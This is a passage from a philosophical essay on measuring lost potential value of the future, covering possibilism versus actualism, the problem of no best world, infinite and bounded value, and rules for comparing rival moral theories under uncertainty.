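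Possibilists hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than accepting actually would. Both agree about what he is able to do. Suppose that accepting and following through is worth 100, declining is worth 60, and accepting without following through is worth 0. The best achievable outcome is then worth 100 for a possibilist and 60 for an actualist, so a professor who declines achieves 60% of the best achievable value on the possibilist view and 100% on the actualist view.

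The main objection to possibilism is that it can require someone to take the first step towards the worst outcome. Suppose the student would commit suicide after getting no job offers. Possibilists would still have to say that the professor ought to accept, even if he knows he won't write the review. They reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write it, and a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write it. This is coherent, but a friend would want him to act on the conditional duty.

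Actualism lets the professor escape a duty to help his student merely because he is the kind of person who wouldn't do it. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today. It is hard to accept that a murder could become obligatory because the murderer would otherwise choose to commit ten.

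Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, answer that what someone ought to do depends on which options we are comparing. Among complete courses of action, the professor ought to accept and write the review. Between accepting and declining today, he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted. He can't do both, but he can avoid violating either obligation. If he accepted and wrote the review, he would have had no obligation to decline. A drawback of this view is that he ought to accept and write the review, yet it isn't true that he ought to accept. Critics also complain that the theory doesn't specify which obligation he should act on.

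This answer works better for measuring a shortfall than for giving advice. The professor reached 60% of what he could have done over the whole period and 100% of what he could have secured by today's choice alone. His future laziness counts as part of the shortfall in the first figure but is taken as given in the second.

Both positions assume there is a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* develops a third position for people who think free choice requires an open future. If all we have is a probability that he will write the review, he should accept when that probability is above 60%, because accepting then has the higher expected value. The best he can achieve today therefore rises with his reliability.

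### Whose options count

Ord describes humanity's potential as what it can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human". *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that he would include any new moral agents we create. Effects on animals and other beings count towards the value of the future, but only moral agents determine how much of that value is achievable.

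The takeover left potential at 80, assuming humanity follows its best course, because "each and every human" includes the dictators. Suppose instead that we count only the choices of the dictators' subjects, and that their best possible resistance would raise the chance of overthrow from 1% to 5%. If overthrow restores the earlier prospects, with an expected value of 10, the best they can achieve is 0.5, so the takeover has destroyed almost all of their potential. Greaves's objection to the third reading therefore applies when "humanity" means everyone, but the reading gives a sensible result for a group that excludes the people who caused the catastrophe.

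Generations are also separate agents. Suppose one generation can either settle space immediately under mediocre rules, which leads to a future worth 50, or leave the decision to the next generation. The next generation could use the delay to agree on good rules, for a future worth 100, but it would actually fight over territory, for a future worth 20.

| Whose choices can vary | Best achievable | Score if the first generation settles now | Score if it waits |
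|---|---|---|---|
| The first generation's | 50 | 100% | 40% |
| Both generations' | 100 | 50% | 20% |

If both generations were a single person, this would be Professor Procrastinate's problem again. A possibilist would recommend waiting, and an actualist would recommend settling now. But possibilists refuse to make allowances only for an agent's own future choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman, who defends possibilism, holds that what matters is what one can control, and the first generation can't control the second. Both views therefore recommend settling now. The objection about bad character doesn't apply either, because the first generation isn't excusing its own faults. The two views disagree only when someone treats both generations as one agent, "humanity".

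*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, describes a hypothetical future in which small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the chance of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Following it would mean choosing the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as such a catastrophe.

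The paper measures an action against a baseline in which the agent simply wastes the time or money available:

**impact = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without catastrophe on the baseline) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in that value)**

If a future without a world government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, creating a world government gains 0.01 × 1 from greater safety and loses 1 × 0.05 from lower quality. The overall impact is −0.04, so the governments should refuse, and the best expected value they can achieve is 0.99. Humanity as a whole could achieve 1, because it includes the terrorists, who could decide not to use their weapons.

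## When no future is best

All of these figures depend on there being an achievable future that is at least as good as every other. Philosophers of religion have long argued about whether there is a best possible world, since a perfect creator would presumably want to make it.

In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a set of excerpts from his *Theodicy*, Leibniz argues that God "cannot but have chosen the best". He holds that God never acts without a reason. If worlds got better without end, God would have had no reason to choose any one of them, and so would have made nothing. Leibniz compares this to deciding to make a sphere with no reason for any particular size. Since a world does exist, he concludes that there is a best possible world and that we live in it.

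The usual objection to the idea of a best possible world is that any world could be improved. Leibniz accepts this about individual creatures but not about the universe, which he considers infinite because it will last forever. But an everlasting universe of contented people seems worse than one of overjoyed people, so being infinite doesn't make a universe the best.

In *Can God be Free?*, Rowe (2002) reports two reasons the philosopher Thomas Morris gives for doubting that there is a best world. The first is that for any world with *n* good things in it, we can conceive of a greater world with *n* + 1, which suggests an endless series of better worlds. The second is that there may be no single scale for weighing all kinds of goods, so two worlds could each be better in some respects without either being better overall. In that case, there may be several worlds that no other world surpasses,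 but no single best one.

### A creator who could always do better

Rowe argues that if for every possible world there is a better one, then no perfect being created a world. His main premise is that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, then a morally better being is possible. Whatever world a creator made, it could have made a better one, so a morally better being would be possible. The creator would therefore not be perfect, because no being could be better than a perfect one.

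The philosopher Norman Kretzmann objects that nobody is at fault for failing to do the logically impossible, and creating the best world is impossible if there isn't one. Rowe agrees, but he criticises the creator because, whichever world it made, it could have made a particular better one and knowingly didn't.

*How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) answers with a story about an all-powerful creator called Jove. He sets aside unacceptable worlds, such as those in which some lives are not worth living. He numbers the rest from 1 upwards in order of goodness and builds a device that picks a number at random, and it picks 777. Another creator, Juno, uses an identical device and gets 999. Her world is better than Jove's only because she was luckier, so she isn't morally better. If Jove had refused to create any world that was worse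 than another he could create, he would have created nothing, which is far worse.

Rowe replies with a third creator, Thor, who won't create any of the worlds from 1 to 800 while he can create a better one, and who ends up with world 888. Thor has higher standards than Jove, which seems to make him morally better. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1996), in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask why Thor draws the line where he does. If his reason is that the worlds above the line are better, the same reasoning rules out every world, and he should create nothing. If he has no reason, his choice is as arbitrary as Jove's. Rowe answers that Thor and Jove can both follow the principle of rejecting any world below their minimum standard, and differ only in where they set that minimum.

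The random device adds little to the story. No device can give every whole number an equal chance, because infinitely many equal chances add up to either zero or infinity, not one. So every device has some number it will almost certainly not exceed, and a second device that added a thousand to every result would do better. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder recognise that choosing a device raises the original problem again. They concede that Jove could have picked world 777 without a device, and say that this would not have reflected badly on him either.

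That seems right about blame, since a standard that every option fails can't guide anyone. It is less convincing as a reply to Rowe, who claims only that a better creator is possible, not that Jove did anything wrong. Even if Jove is blameless, his world can't be scored against a best world. If a world's value is proportional to its number, world 777 is 78% as good as world 1,000 and 0.08% as good as world 1,000,000, and there is no special reason to use either of those worlds as the standard.

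### Series with and without a limit

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. When should its owner drink it? Whichever day she chooses, the next day would have been better, but if she always waits for a better day, she never drinks it.

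Whether we can still measure a shortfall depends on how the wine improves. Suppose first that it is worth 1 − 1/*n* on day *n*. Its value is 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100, and it approaches 1 but never reaches it. There is no best day, but in place of a maximum we can use the limit, 1, which is the smallest number that no day's value exceeds. The wine's value on day 10 is then 90% of the limit.

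The definition of the fraction by gambles needs only a small change: because there is no best future to offer as a prize, we offer futures close to the limit instead. A future worth 0.6 is better than a 60% chance of any future in the series and nothing of value otherwise. But it is worse than a 61% chance of the future worth 0.99, because 0.61 × 0.99 is about 0.604.

Now suppose the wine is worth *n* on day *n*. There is no best day, so no day can be scored as a fraction of the best. Day 100 is 10% as good as day 1,000 and 1% as good as day 10,000, and the percentage approaches zero as the comparison day gets later. If we scored day 100 at zero, we would have to score every other day at zero too, and the score would no longer distinguish good days from bad ones.

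The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice, in which an agent can produce some value now or wait for the chance to produce more. An agent who always chooses the best option, or who accepts only options that are almost the best, postpones forever and produces nothing. In the first wine series, by contrast, an owner who will settle for 99% of the limit can drink on day 100.

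Even when there is a limit, waiting forever doesn't achieve it. The wine's value approaches 1, but an owner who never opens the bottle gets 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this a "discontinuity at infinity", where a series of apparently sensible choices ends in a result far worse than one would expect from the values along the way. Space settlement could have the same problem. A year's delay puts so few galaxies out of reach that another year of planning may always seem worthwhile, and people who accepted that argument every year would never settle anything.

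### Several unbeaten futures

An incomplete ranking can lack a best option even when there are only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. Neither is better for her. A seventh day would improve the holiday but still not make it better than the course. If the original options were equally good, any improvement to the holiday would make it better than the course, so they are not equally good. Neither the longer holiday nor the course is worse than the other, and neither is best.

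Two options could be incomparable in Chang's sense because "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all false of them or, as Broome argues, because these words are vague and the claims are neither true nor false. Chang doubts that any two options are incomparable, and would allow that Kay's holiday and course may be on a par. Parity wouldn't help with measurement, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so no pair of numbers can represent two things that are on a par.

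If the ranking is incomplete only because the weights of different goods are vague, we can still give each future a range of scores. Suppose a scholarly civilisation scores 10 for knowledge and 4 for happiness, a blissful one scores 4 and 10, and a modest one scores 5 for both. Suppose also that any weight for knowledge between 40% and 60% is acceptable, and happiness gets the rest.

| Weight on knowledge | Scholarly | Blissful | Modest | Modest as a share of the best |
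|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.6 | 5 | 66% |
| 50% | 7 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 60% | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5 | 66% |

The modest civilisation achieves between 66% and 71% of the best future's value on every acceptable weighting, although nothing settles which of the other two futures is best. A wider range of weights would usually give a wider range of scores. If the goods have no weights at all, this method doesn't work, and we can only say which futures are unbeaten.

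A civilisation can fall short even when no future is best. Broome illustrates this with the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they are not equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back at the foot of it. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Similarly, a civilisation could spend a million years preparing for the scholarly future and then switch to a poorer version of the blissful one. Each decision might be defensible, but the civilisation would end up worse off than if it had chosen the blissful future from the start.

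### What finite resources guarantee

The real future could have any of these structures. If the matter and energy within reach are finite and allow only finitely many different histories, a complete ranking must have a best history, or several tied for best. If histories can vary continuously, their values might approach a limit without reaching it, but we could measure lost value against that limit just as well.

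This second case requires an upper limit on how much value a given amount of matter can hold, which finite resources don't guarantee. *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) raises the question of whether one source of value, such as a major aesthetic pleasure, could be infinitely more valuable than another, such as a minor pleasure of taste. If so, one person moved by a symphony would be worth infinitely more than a galaxy full of people enjoying good meals. This view violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of the symphony would be better than a guarantee of all the meals.

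The resources may not be finite either, if dark energy thins out quickly enough. As Forethought notes, the universe as a whole may be infinite even if we can reach only a finite part of it, and it may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019), in *Infinity in ethics*, distinguish cases where a single thing has infinite value from cases where every part has finite value but the total is infinite or undefined. An infinite universe full of ordinary lives would be an example of the second kind.

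### Two infinite worlds

Two hypothetical worlds each contain infinitely many planets, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the full world, one happy person lives on every planet. In the half-empty world, one happy person lives on each even-numbered planet and the others are empty. If each person adds one unit of value, both totals are infinite, so comparing totals doesn't rank either world above the other. Infinity divided by infinity is also undefined, so the half-empty world's value can't be expressed as a fraction of the full world's.

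Comparing the worlds planet by planet favours the full one, because every odd-numbered planet gains a happy person and no planet loses one. But suppose the same people exist in both worlds. The person on planet 1 of the full world lives on planet 2 of the half-empty one, the person on planet 2 lives on planet 4, and so on. Everyone is then equally happy in both worlds, so the full world is better for nobody.

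Averages don't solve the problem, because they depend on the order in which we count the planets. In numerical order, half the planets in the half-empty world are inhabited, so it seems 50% as good as the full world. But we could count two even-numbered planets for each odd one, in the order 2, 4, 1, 6, 8, 3 and so on. We would still reach every planet eventually, but two thirds of those we count would be inhabited, so the half-empty world would seem 67% as good. Distance from Earth doesn't seem to matter morally, so it is hard to justify fixing the order by counting outwards from Earth.

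Forethought avoids much of this by valuing only the difference that Earth-originating life makes. If humanity can affect only 20 billion galaxies, everything outside them is the same in every future we compare, and the difference is finite. But cancelling the rest of the universe means comparing worlds place by place, and that method is open to dispute, as the two infinite worlds show. It also gives no finite answer if our influence is infinite, for example because our descendants never die out.

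### Putting a bound on value

On a bounded view, value has an upper limit even if there is always a better future. For example, a future of size *n* might be worth *n* / (*n* + *K*), where *K* sets how quickly extra size adds less value. If *K* is 1, futures of size 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the values approach 1. Every future then has a score, but the score depends on *K*. A future of size 100 scores 99% if *K* is 1, 50% if *K* is 100 and 9% if *K* is 1,000.

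We have a reason to accept some upper limit on value besides wanting a score. If value has no upper limit, we can describe a prospect with a half chance of a future worth 2, a quarter chance of one worth 4, an eighth chance of one worth 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Any chance of getting this prospect, with extinction otherwise, is then better than a guarantee of any future of finite value. This violates continuity, one of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Someone who wants all four to hold for prospects like this one therefore has to accept an upper limit.

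The drawback is extreme caution near the limit. If *K* is 100, a future of size 10,000 scores slightly more than 0.99. A gamble with a 99% chance of a larger future and a 1% chance of extinction scores less than 0.99, however large that future is. So on this view, the guaranteed future is better than the gamble, even if the larger future is a trillion times its size. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call such views "timid" and views with the opposite fault "reckless". Forethought gives an example of the second kind. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

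Beckstead and Thomas argue that it is hard to avoid both recklessness and timidity. Suppose we start with a guaranteed good future and are offered a series of trades, each of which lowers our chance of success by 1% of its current level but makes the prize as much larger as we like. Every trade looks worth making, but after 1,146 of them the chance of getting anything is below 0.001%. It is reckless to make them all, and timid to refuse at some point however large the prize. The remaining option is to give up transitivity and say that each gamble is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

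It also matters what the bound applies to. Forethought points out that if it applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. Humanity's contribution would be so small beside everything else that value would still rise almost in proportion to the resources we used. If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, it can make a practical difference, but the view then violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

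Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, and humanity can either do nothing or carry out a plan. The plan adds 11 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 9 if it is worth 10. It therefore replaces an even chance of a universe worth 0 or 10 with an even chance of one worth 1 or 11, which is clearly better. But a view that counts losses in full and compresses large gains might count the gain of 11 as only 5. The plan would then have an average value of −2, making it worse than doing nothing.

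### Settling for good enough

Another response is to stop looking for the best and accept something good enough. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker discusses a genie who offers you any level of wellbeing you like, with no maximum. He reports that the philosopher Roy Sorensen thinks any choice would be irrational, while Pollock and several others think you can rationally name some arbitrarily high level.

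Tucker doesn't count this as satisficing, which he defines as aiming at a good enough amount purely for its own sake. Someone who answers the genie may want as much wellbeing as possible and name a number only because there is no highest one. He finds no good argument so far that satisficing in his sense is ever appropriate, but he also thinks the three main objections to it fail.

For a baseline, where we set the threshold matters more than why we stop there. If we call a future worth 1,000 good enough and give it the value one, a future worth 100 scores 10%. But this score measures the distance to a threshold we chose. A more ambitious person might set the threshold at 10,000, as Thor set a higher one than Jove, and give the future worth 100 a score of 1%. A threshold can still be useful if we have an independent reason for it, such as the level at which everyone has a life free of severe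 suffering. The shortfall then measures how far a future is from being decent, and a future with no shortfall can still leave enormous room for improvement.

### A percentile of an endless distribution

Forethought's percentile still exists when values go on rising forever, but small changes to the cut-off can then greatly change the unit.

Suppose every future is worth at least 1, and the chance that the future is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*. The chance that it is worth more than 1,000 is then one in a thousand, and the chance that it is worth more than 10,000 is one in ten thousand. A future worth 100 is therefore 10% as good as the 99.9th percentile but 1% as good as the 99.99th. The table compares this distribution with two others in which very high values are rarer.

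| Chance of exceeding *x* | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile | 99.999th percentile | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−*x*) | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 1/*x*² | 32 | 100 | 316 | 2 |
| 1/*x* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Infinite |

In the first row, moving from the 99.9th to the 99.99th percentile raises the unit by a third, so the choice between them makes little difference. In the last row, the same move multiplies the unit by ten, and each further nine added to the percentile multiplies it by ten again. Two people who agree about every possible future and every probability could therefore defend different scores, 10% if they think a one-in-a-thousand future is already exceptionally good and 1% if they insist on one in ten thousand.

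The last row also has an infinite average, although every future in it has a finite value. On Forethought's scale, the average value of the future would be infinitely greater than the value of the best feasible future. The series' opening calculation, which values surviving futures at 10% of the best, would be impossible with these probabilities.

An upper limit on value would make the average finite. If value were capped at a million, with the chance of anything higher moved to exactly a million, the average would be about 15. With a cap of a trillion, it would be about 29. Raising the cap from a million to a trillion would cut the score of a future worth 100 from one ten-thousandth of the maximum to one ten-billionth, but its score against either percentile would not change. So a percentile is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know how high value can go, provided they say which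 percentile they used and how quickly they think the chances fall as value rises.

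## Rules for putting rival moral theories on one scale

A percentile, a limit or a physical maximum can measure value under only one moral view at a time. People who are unsure which view is correct need to combine several, but each view has its own unit.

Total utilitarianism ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. Suppose a government can choose one of four futures.

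| Future | People (billions) | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 175 | 1 | 175 |
| B | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 63 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Future A is best on the total view and future C is best on the average view. Moving from A to B loses 70 billion units of total wellbeing and gains 6 units of average wellbeing. Neither theory gives a way to compare these two amounts. The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions don't provide one either, because they don't fix the size of either theory's unit.

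### A decision that depends on the exchange rate

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. A person's credence in a theory is their confidence in it, from 0 to 1.

**expected choice-worthiness of an option = sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × choice-worthiness of the option on that theory)**

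The rule treats moral uncertainty like any other risk. Someone who thinks eating meat is probably harmless but possibly a grave wrong has a reason to avoid it, just as they have a reason to avoid a small chance of a serious accident.

But the sum makes sense only if the theories share a unit. Suppose the government has equal credence in the two views, and one unit of average wellbeing is worth *r* billion units of total wellbeing. Then A is the right choice if *r* is below about 11.7, B if it is between 11.7 and 21, and C if it is above 21.

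One seemingly natural way to compare the two theories is to assume they agree about a world with only one person, where total and average wellbeing are the same. One unit of average wellbeing is then worth one unit of total wellbeing, so the 6 units gained by moving from A to B are negligible next to the 70 billion lost. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to this "swamping" of one theory by the other. In his example, a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. At the one-person exchange rate, someone should support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

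If the theories instead agreed about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism would determine almost every real choice. Hedden thinks no fixed rate solves the problem, because for a given fall in average wellbeing, the average view prevails when the population grows a little and the total view when it grows a lot. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that the total view will swamp the average one, but most writers have looked for another way to set the rate.

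### Five rules on one table

One approach is normalization, which picks a feature of each theory's value function and treats it as the same size in every theory. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, 2020) compares several such rules.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the zero-one rule, which gives every moral theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Health economists similarly treat the distance from death to full health as equal for everyone. A closely related rule would score each theory's best feasible future at one and extinction at zero, then average the scores.

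Max-mean makes the distance from the average option to the best one equal across theories. Mean-min does the same for the distance from the worst option to the average one. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned max-mean to show that the zero-one rule was arbitrary, and Amartya Sen mentioned a rule equivalent to mean-min for the same purpose.

Variance normalization gives each theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For average wellbeing, the mean of the four futures is 6, and they differ from it by −5, 1, 3 and 1. The squares add up to 36, so the variance is 9 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 3. For total wellbeing, the mean is 98 and the differences are 77, 7, −35 and −49, so the variance is 2,401 and the standard deviation is 49. Three units of average wellbeing therefore count as much as 49 billion units of total wellbeing, which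 makes *r* about 16.3.

The mean absolute difference rule makes the average gap between two options the same under each theory. The six gaps in average wellbeing are 6, 8, 6, 2, 0 and 2, and their mean is 4. The gaps in total wellbeing have a mean of 70, so *r* is 70/4, or 17.5.

To get the scores below, we take each future's distance from the mean under each theory, divide it by the spread, and average the two results.

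| Rule | Spread of totals | Spread of averages | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 126 | 8 | −0.01 | **0.09** | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Max-mean | 77 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.21 | **0.27** | −0.15 |
| Mean-min | 49 | 5 | **0.29** | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Variance | 49 | 3 | −0.05 | **0.24** | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| Mean absolute difference | 70 | 4 | −0.08 | **0.18** | 0.13 | −0.23 |

Three of the four futures rank best under at least one rule. Under mean-min, a person should choose the future with 175 billion people whose lives are barely worth living. Under max-mean, a person with the same evidence and moral credences should choose the one with 7 billion very happy people.

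### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sepielli's and Sen's suggestion that the choice of rule is arbitrary. They judge rules by a principle of "equal say", under which theories that a person gives equal credence should have equal influence over that person's decisions.

Max-mean and mean-min fail this test because they treat lopsided theories unequally. A theory is top-heavy if it rates most options close to the best and a few far worse, as the average view does with A in the table. It is bottom-heavy if it rates most options close to the worst and a few far better, as the total view does with A. Max-mean gives too much weight to top-heavy theories, so C wins, while mean-min gives too much weight to bottom-heavy ones, so A wins.

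Max-mean can be unfair between a theory and its exact opposite. Suppose one theory scores four options −5, 1, 3 and 1, and another scores them 5, −1, −3 and −1. Someone with equal credence in both should have no preference among the options. Max-mean divides each theory's scores by the gap between its highest and mean scores, which is 3 for the first theory and 5 for the second. The combined ranking therefore matches that of the first theory, which scores most options near its maximum.

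The zero-one rule handles this case correctly but fails in another. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts almost all actions into right and wrong, with the actions in each group being about equally right or equally wrong. Her other 99% is in a form of utilitarianism on which value has an upper limit at ten billion happy lives and a lower limit at ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The zero-one rule makes lying as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the utilitarian one, so under the rule she must not lie, and this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

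Normalizing by variance gives less weight to theories that put most options at one extreme or the other, but this may not be enough to justify lying in Sophie's case. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, with no differences within each group, and her family has four members. Lying is then two standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory. On the utilitarian theory, it is better by four lives divided by that theory's standard deviation. With her credences, Sophie should lie only if that standard deviation is below 198 lives. If many of the options involve thousands of lives, she should still let the murderer in.

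### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. They start from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good can't affect any decision, and suggest measuring a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. For average wellbeing, the nearest uniform scores are all 6, and the straight-line distance from these to the actual scores is √(25 + 1 + 9 + 1) = 6. With four options, this distance is always twice the standard deviation, so equalising distances means equalising variances.

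This result depends on how we measure distance. If we use only the largest difference, the argument supports the zero-one rule. If we add up the absolute differences, it supports a sixth rule, which equalises the mean distance from the median option. For the four futures, that rule sets *r* at exactly 21 and makes B and C tie.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. If we know nothing about how a person divides their credence among theories, and they gain a tiny amount of credence in one theory, the chance that this reverses their ranking of two options is proportional to how far apart that theory places them. Giving each theory an equal chance of changing a decision therefore leads to the mean absolute difference rule. But a change also matters more, by the theory's own standard, when the options are further apart. The chance of a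 change multiplied by its size is proportional to the square of the gap, and equalising this product across theories leads to the variance rule.

Variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that it is the best statistical rule. The second argument is more persuasive because it gives a reason to square the differences. But both arguments depend on equal say being the right aim. Sepielli objects that we can be unfair to people but not to theories, and that if little is at stake according to a theory, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Equal say is easier to defend as a way to reach a decision when there is no real exchange rate to discover.

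### Narrow rules, broad rules and the missing measure

A narrow rule normalizes theories over the options in one decision, as in the table. A broad rule normalizes them over every option a person might ever face. Narrow rules are easier to use but can lead a person to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories.

| Option | Theory R (credence 40%) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
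|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every narrow rule gives each theory the same gap between the options, so the person chooses the one favored by theories that hold most of their credence. They choose Y over X, because R and T have 70%. They choose Z over Y, because R and S have 70%. But they choose X over Z, because S and T have 60%. If all three options are available, they choose Z, although they would choose X if Y were missing.

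Narrow rules also imply that no decision can be more important on one theory than on another. Whether to tell a small lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a follower of Kant, but a narrow rule treats the choice as equally important on both theories. For these reasons Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad rules.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow rules. They doubt that circular choices leave people open to exploitation, and they point out that nobody knows where an option ranks among all possible options. To answer the complaint about stakes, they use variance only for theories that can't be compared, since there is no fact about which of those theories has more at stake.

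A broad rule needs a measure, which assigns each possible option a share of the whole, because the result of counting options would depend on how finely we divide them. If we counted flicking a switch left and flicking it right as two options instead of one, the variance could change even though nothing morally important had. With a measure, the two versions divide the original option's share between them, so the variance stays the same.

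The measure affects the decision, though. The earlier calculation gave each of the four futures a share of 25%. If futures like A instead have a share of 1% and the others 33% each, the standard deviations fall to about 25.8 for total wellbeing and 1.15 for average wellbeing. That raises *r* to about 22.4, and C wins instead of B. To apply the variance rule to whole futures, we would have to know what share of them are enormous and barely happy.

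Critics object that there is no natural measure of this kind. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using a person's fundamental prior, the credences they would have before any evidence, over the options they might face. Some philosophers think reason determines these credences, but others think they are a brute fact about a person's psychology. If they are a brute fact, the exchange rate between total and average wellbeing varies from person to person for reasons unrelated to ethics. This is a serious defect in a measure of lost value, though it is acceptable in a procedure for making up one's own mind.

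A measure lets the variance rule handle many theories that the zero-one rule can't because they have no best or worst option. But very high values must be rare enough for the variance to be finite. In the earlier example where the chance of exceeding *x* is 1/*x*², the variance is infinite, so the rule provides no scale.

### Theories with something in common

Sometimes the content of two theories suggests an exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures. Suppose a world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals makes it worth 500 on the second. If the other possible outcome is an empty world, the zero-one rule shrinks the second theory's scores until its best world is also worth 100. The humans are then worth only 20 on that theory, although the two theories disagree only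 about animals. They conclude that no rule based only on the pattern of a theory's scores, including their variance, describes how theories really compare.

In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney compares moral theories through the values they share. In his example, Clara is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Since both of her theories value pleasure for the same reasons, a unit of pleasure can be the common unit. If she has 70% credence that only pleasure matters, beauty worth 10 units of pleasure on the other theory has an expected value of 3 units. A theory that values two goods can also link theories that each value only one of them.

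When the theories have less in common, the method gives only a range. Simone is unsure whether to be a classical utilitarian or to give double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. The second theory might give more weight to the worse-off than utilitarianism does, or less weight to the better-off. If nothing in the theory settles which, Tarsney suggests that it values a benefit to the worse-off between one and two times as much as utilitarianism does. This range is still enough to settle many choices.

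Tarsney admits that groups of comparable theories may be few and small. Total and average utilitarianism are a hard case for him. Both value wellbeing, but using a unit of wellbeing in a one-person world as their common unit leads back to swamping.

### Comparisons that depend on the person

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) asks what it would mean for a difference in value on one theory to be 3.7 times as great as a difference on another. His answer is a form of constructivism, on which the exchange rate comes from facts about which options are better for someone who is uncertain between the theories, rather than being an independent fact that we must find before deciding. For example, if two particular options are equally good for a person with equal credence in the total and average views, then one unit of average wellbeing is worth 21 billion units of total wellbeing.

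This gives the comparison a clear meaning, but we can't then use the exchange rate to learn how B compares with C, because we derived the rate from that judgement. The rate can still help with other choices, since a rate fixed by one pair of futures applies to every pair. The philosopher Jacob Ross had earlier suggested working backwards from judgements about what is rational. Tarsney objects that Ross's method doesn't explain why a particular rate is correct, though a constructivist can reply that there is nothing further to explain.

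*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) bases the comparison between moral theories on a person's desires. In its example, a lottery winner chooses between a malaria charity and their own family. They have 40% credence in an impartial theory that scores the charity 1,000 and the family 10, and 60% in a family-centred theory that scores the charity 40 and the family 60. The expected choice-worthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But multiplying the second theory's scores by 100 would represent that theory just as well, and the family would then score higher, with 3,604 against 2,800 for the charity.

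Makins thinks the mistake is taking numbers from moral theories. When people are uncertain about ordinary facts, decision theory uses their own preferences, so he asks how strongly the winner would prefer each option if a given theory were true. Suppose they would prefer giving the money to the charity by 50 points if the impartial theory were true, and to the family by 40 points if the other theory were true. If they give the impartial theory a 40% chance of being true and the other 60%, the method favors the family, because 0.6 × 40 is more than 0.4 × 50. Both numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so they share a scale. The method also works for rules like the Ten Commandments, which assign no scores.

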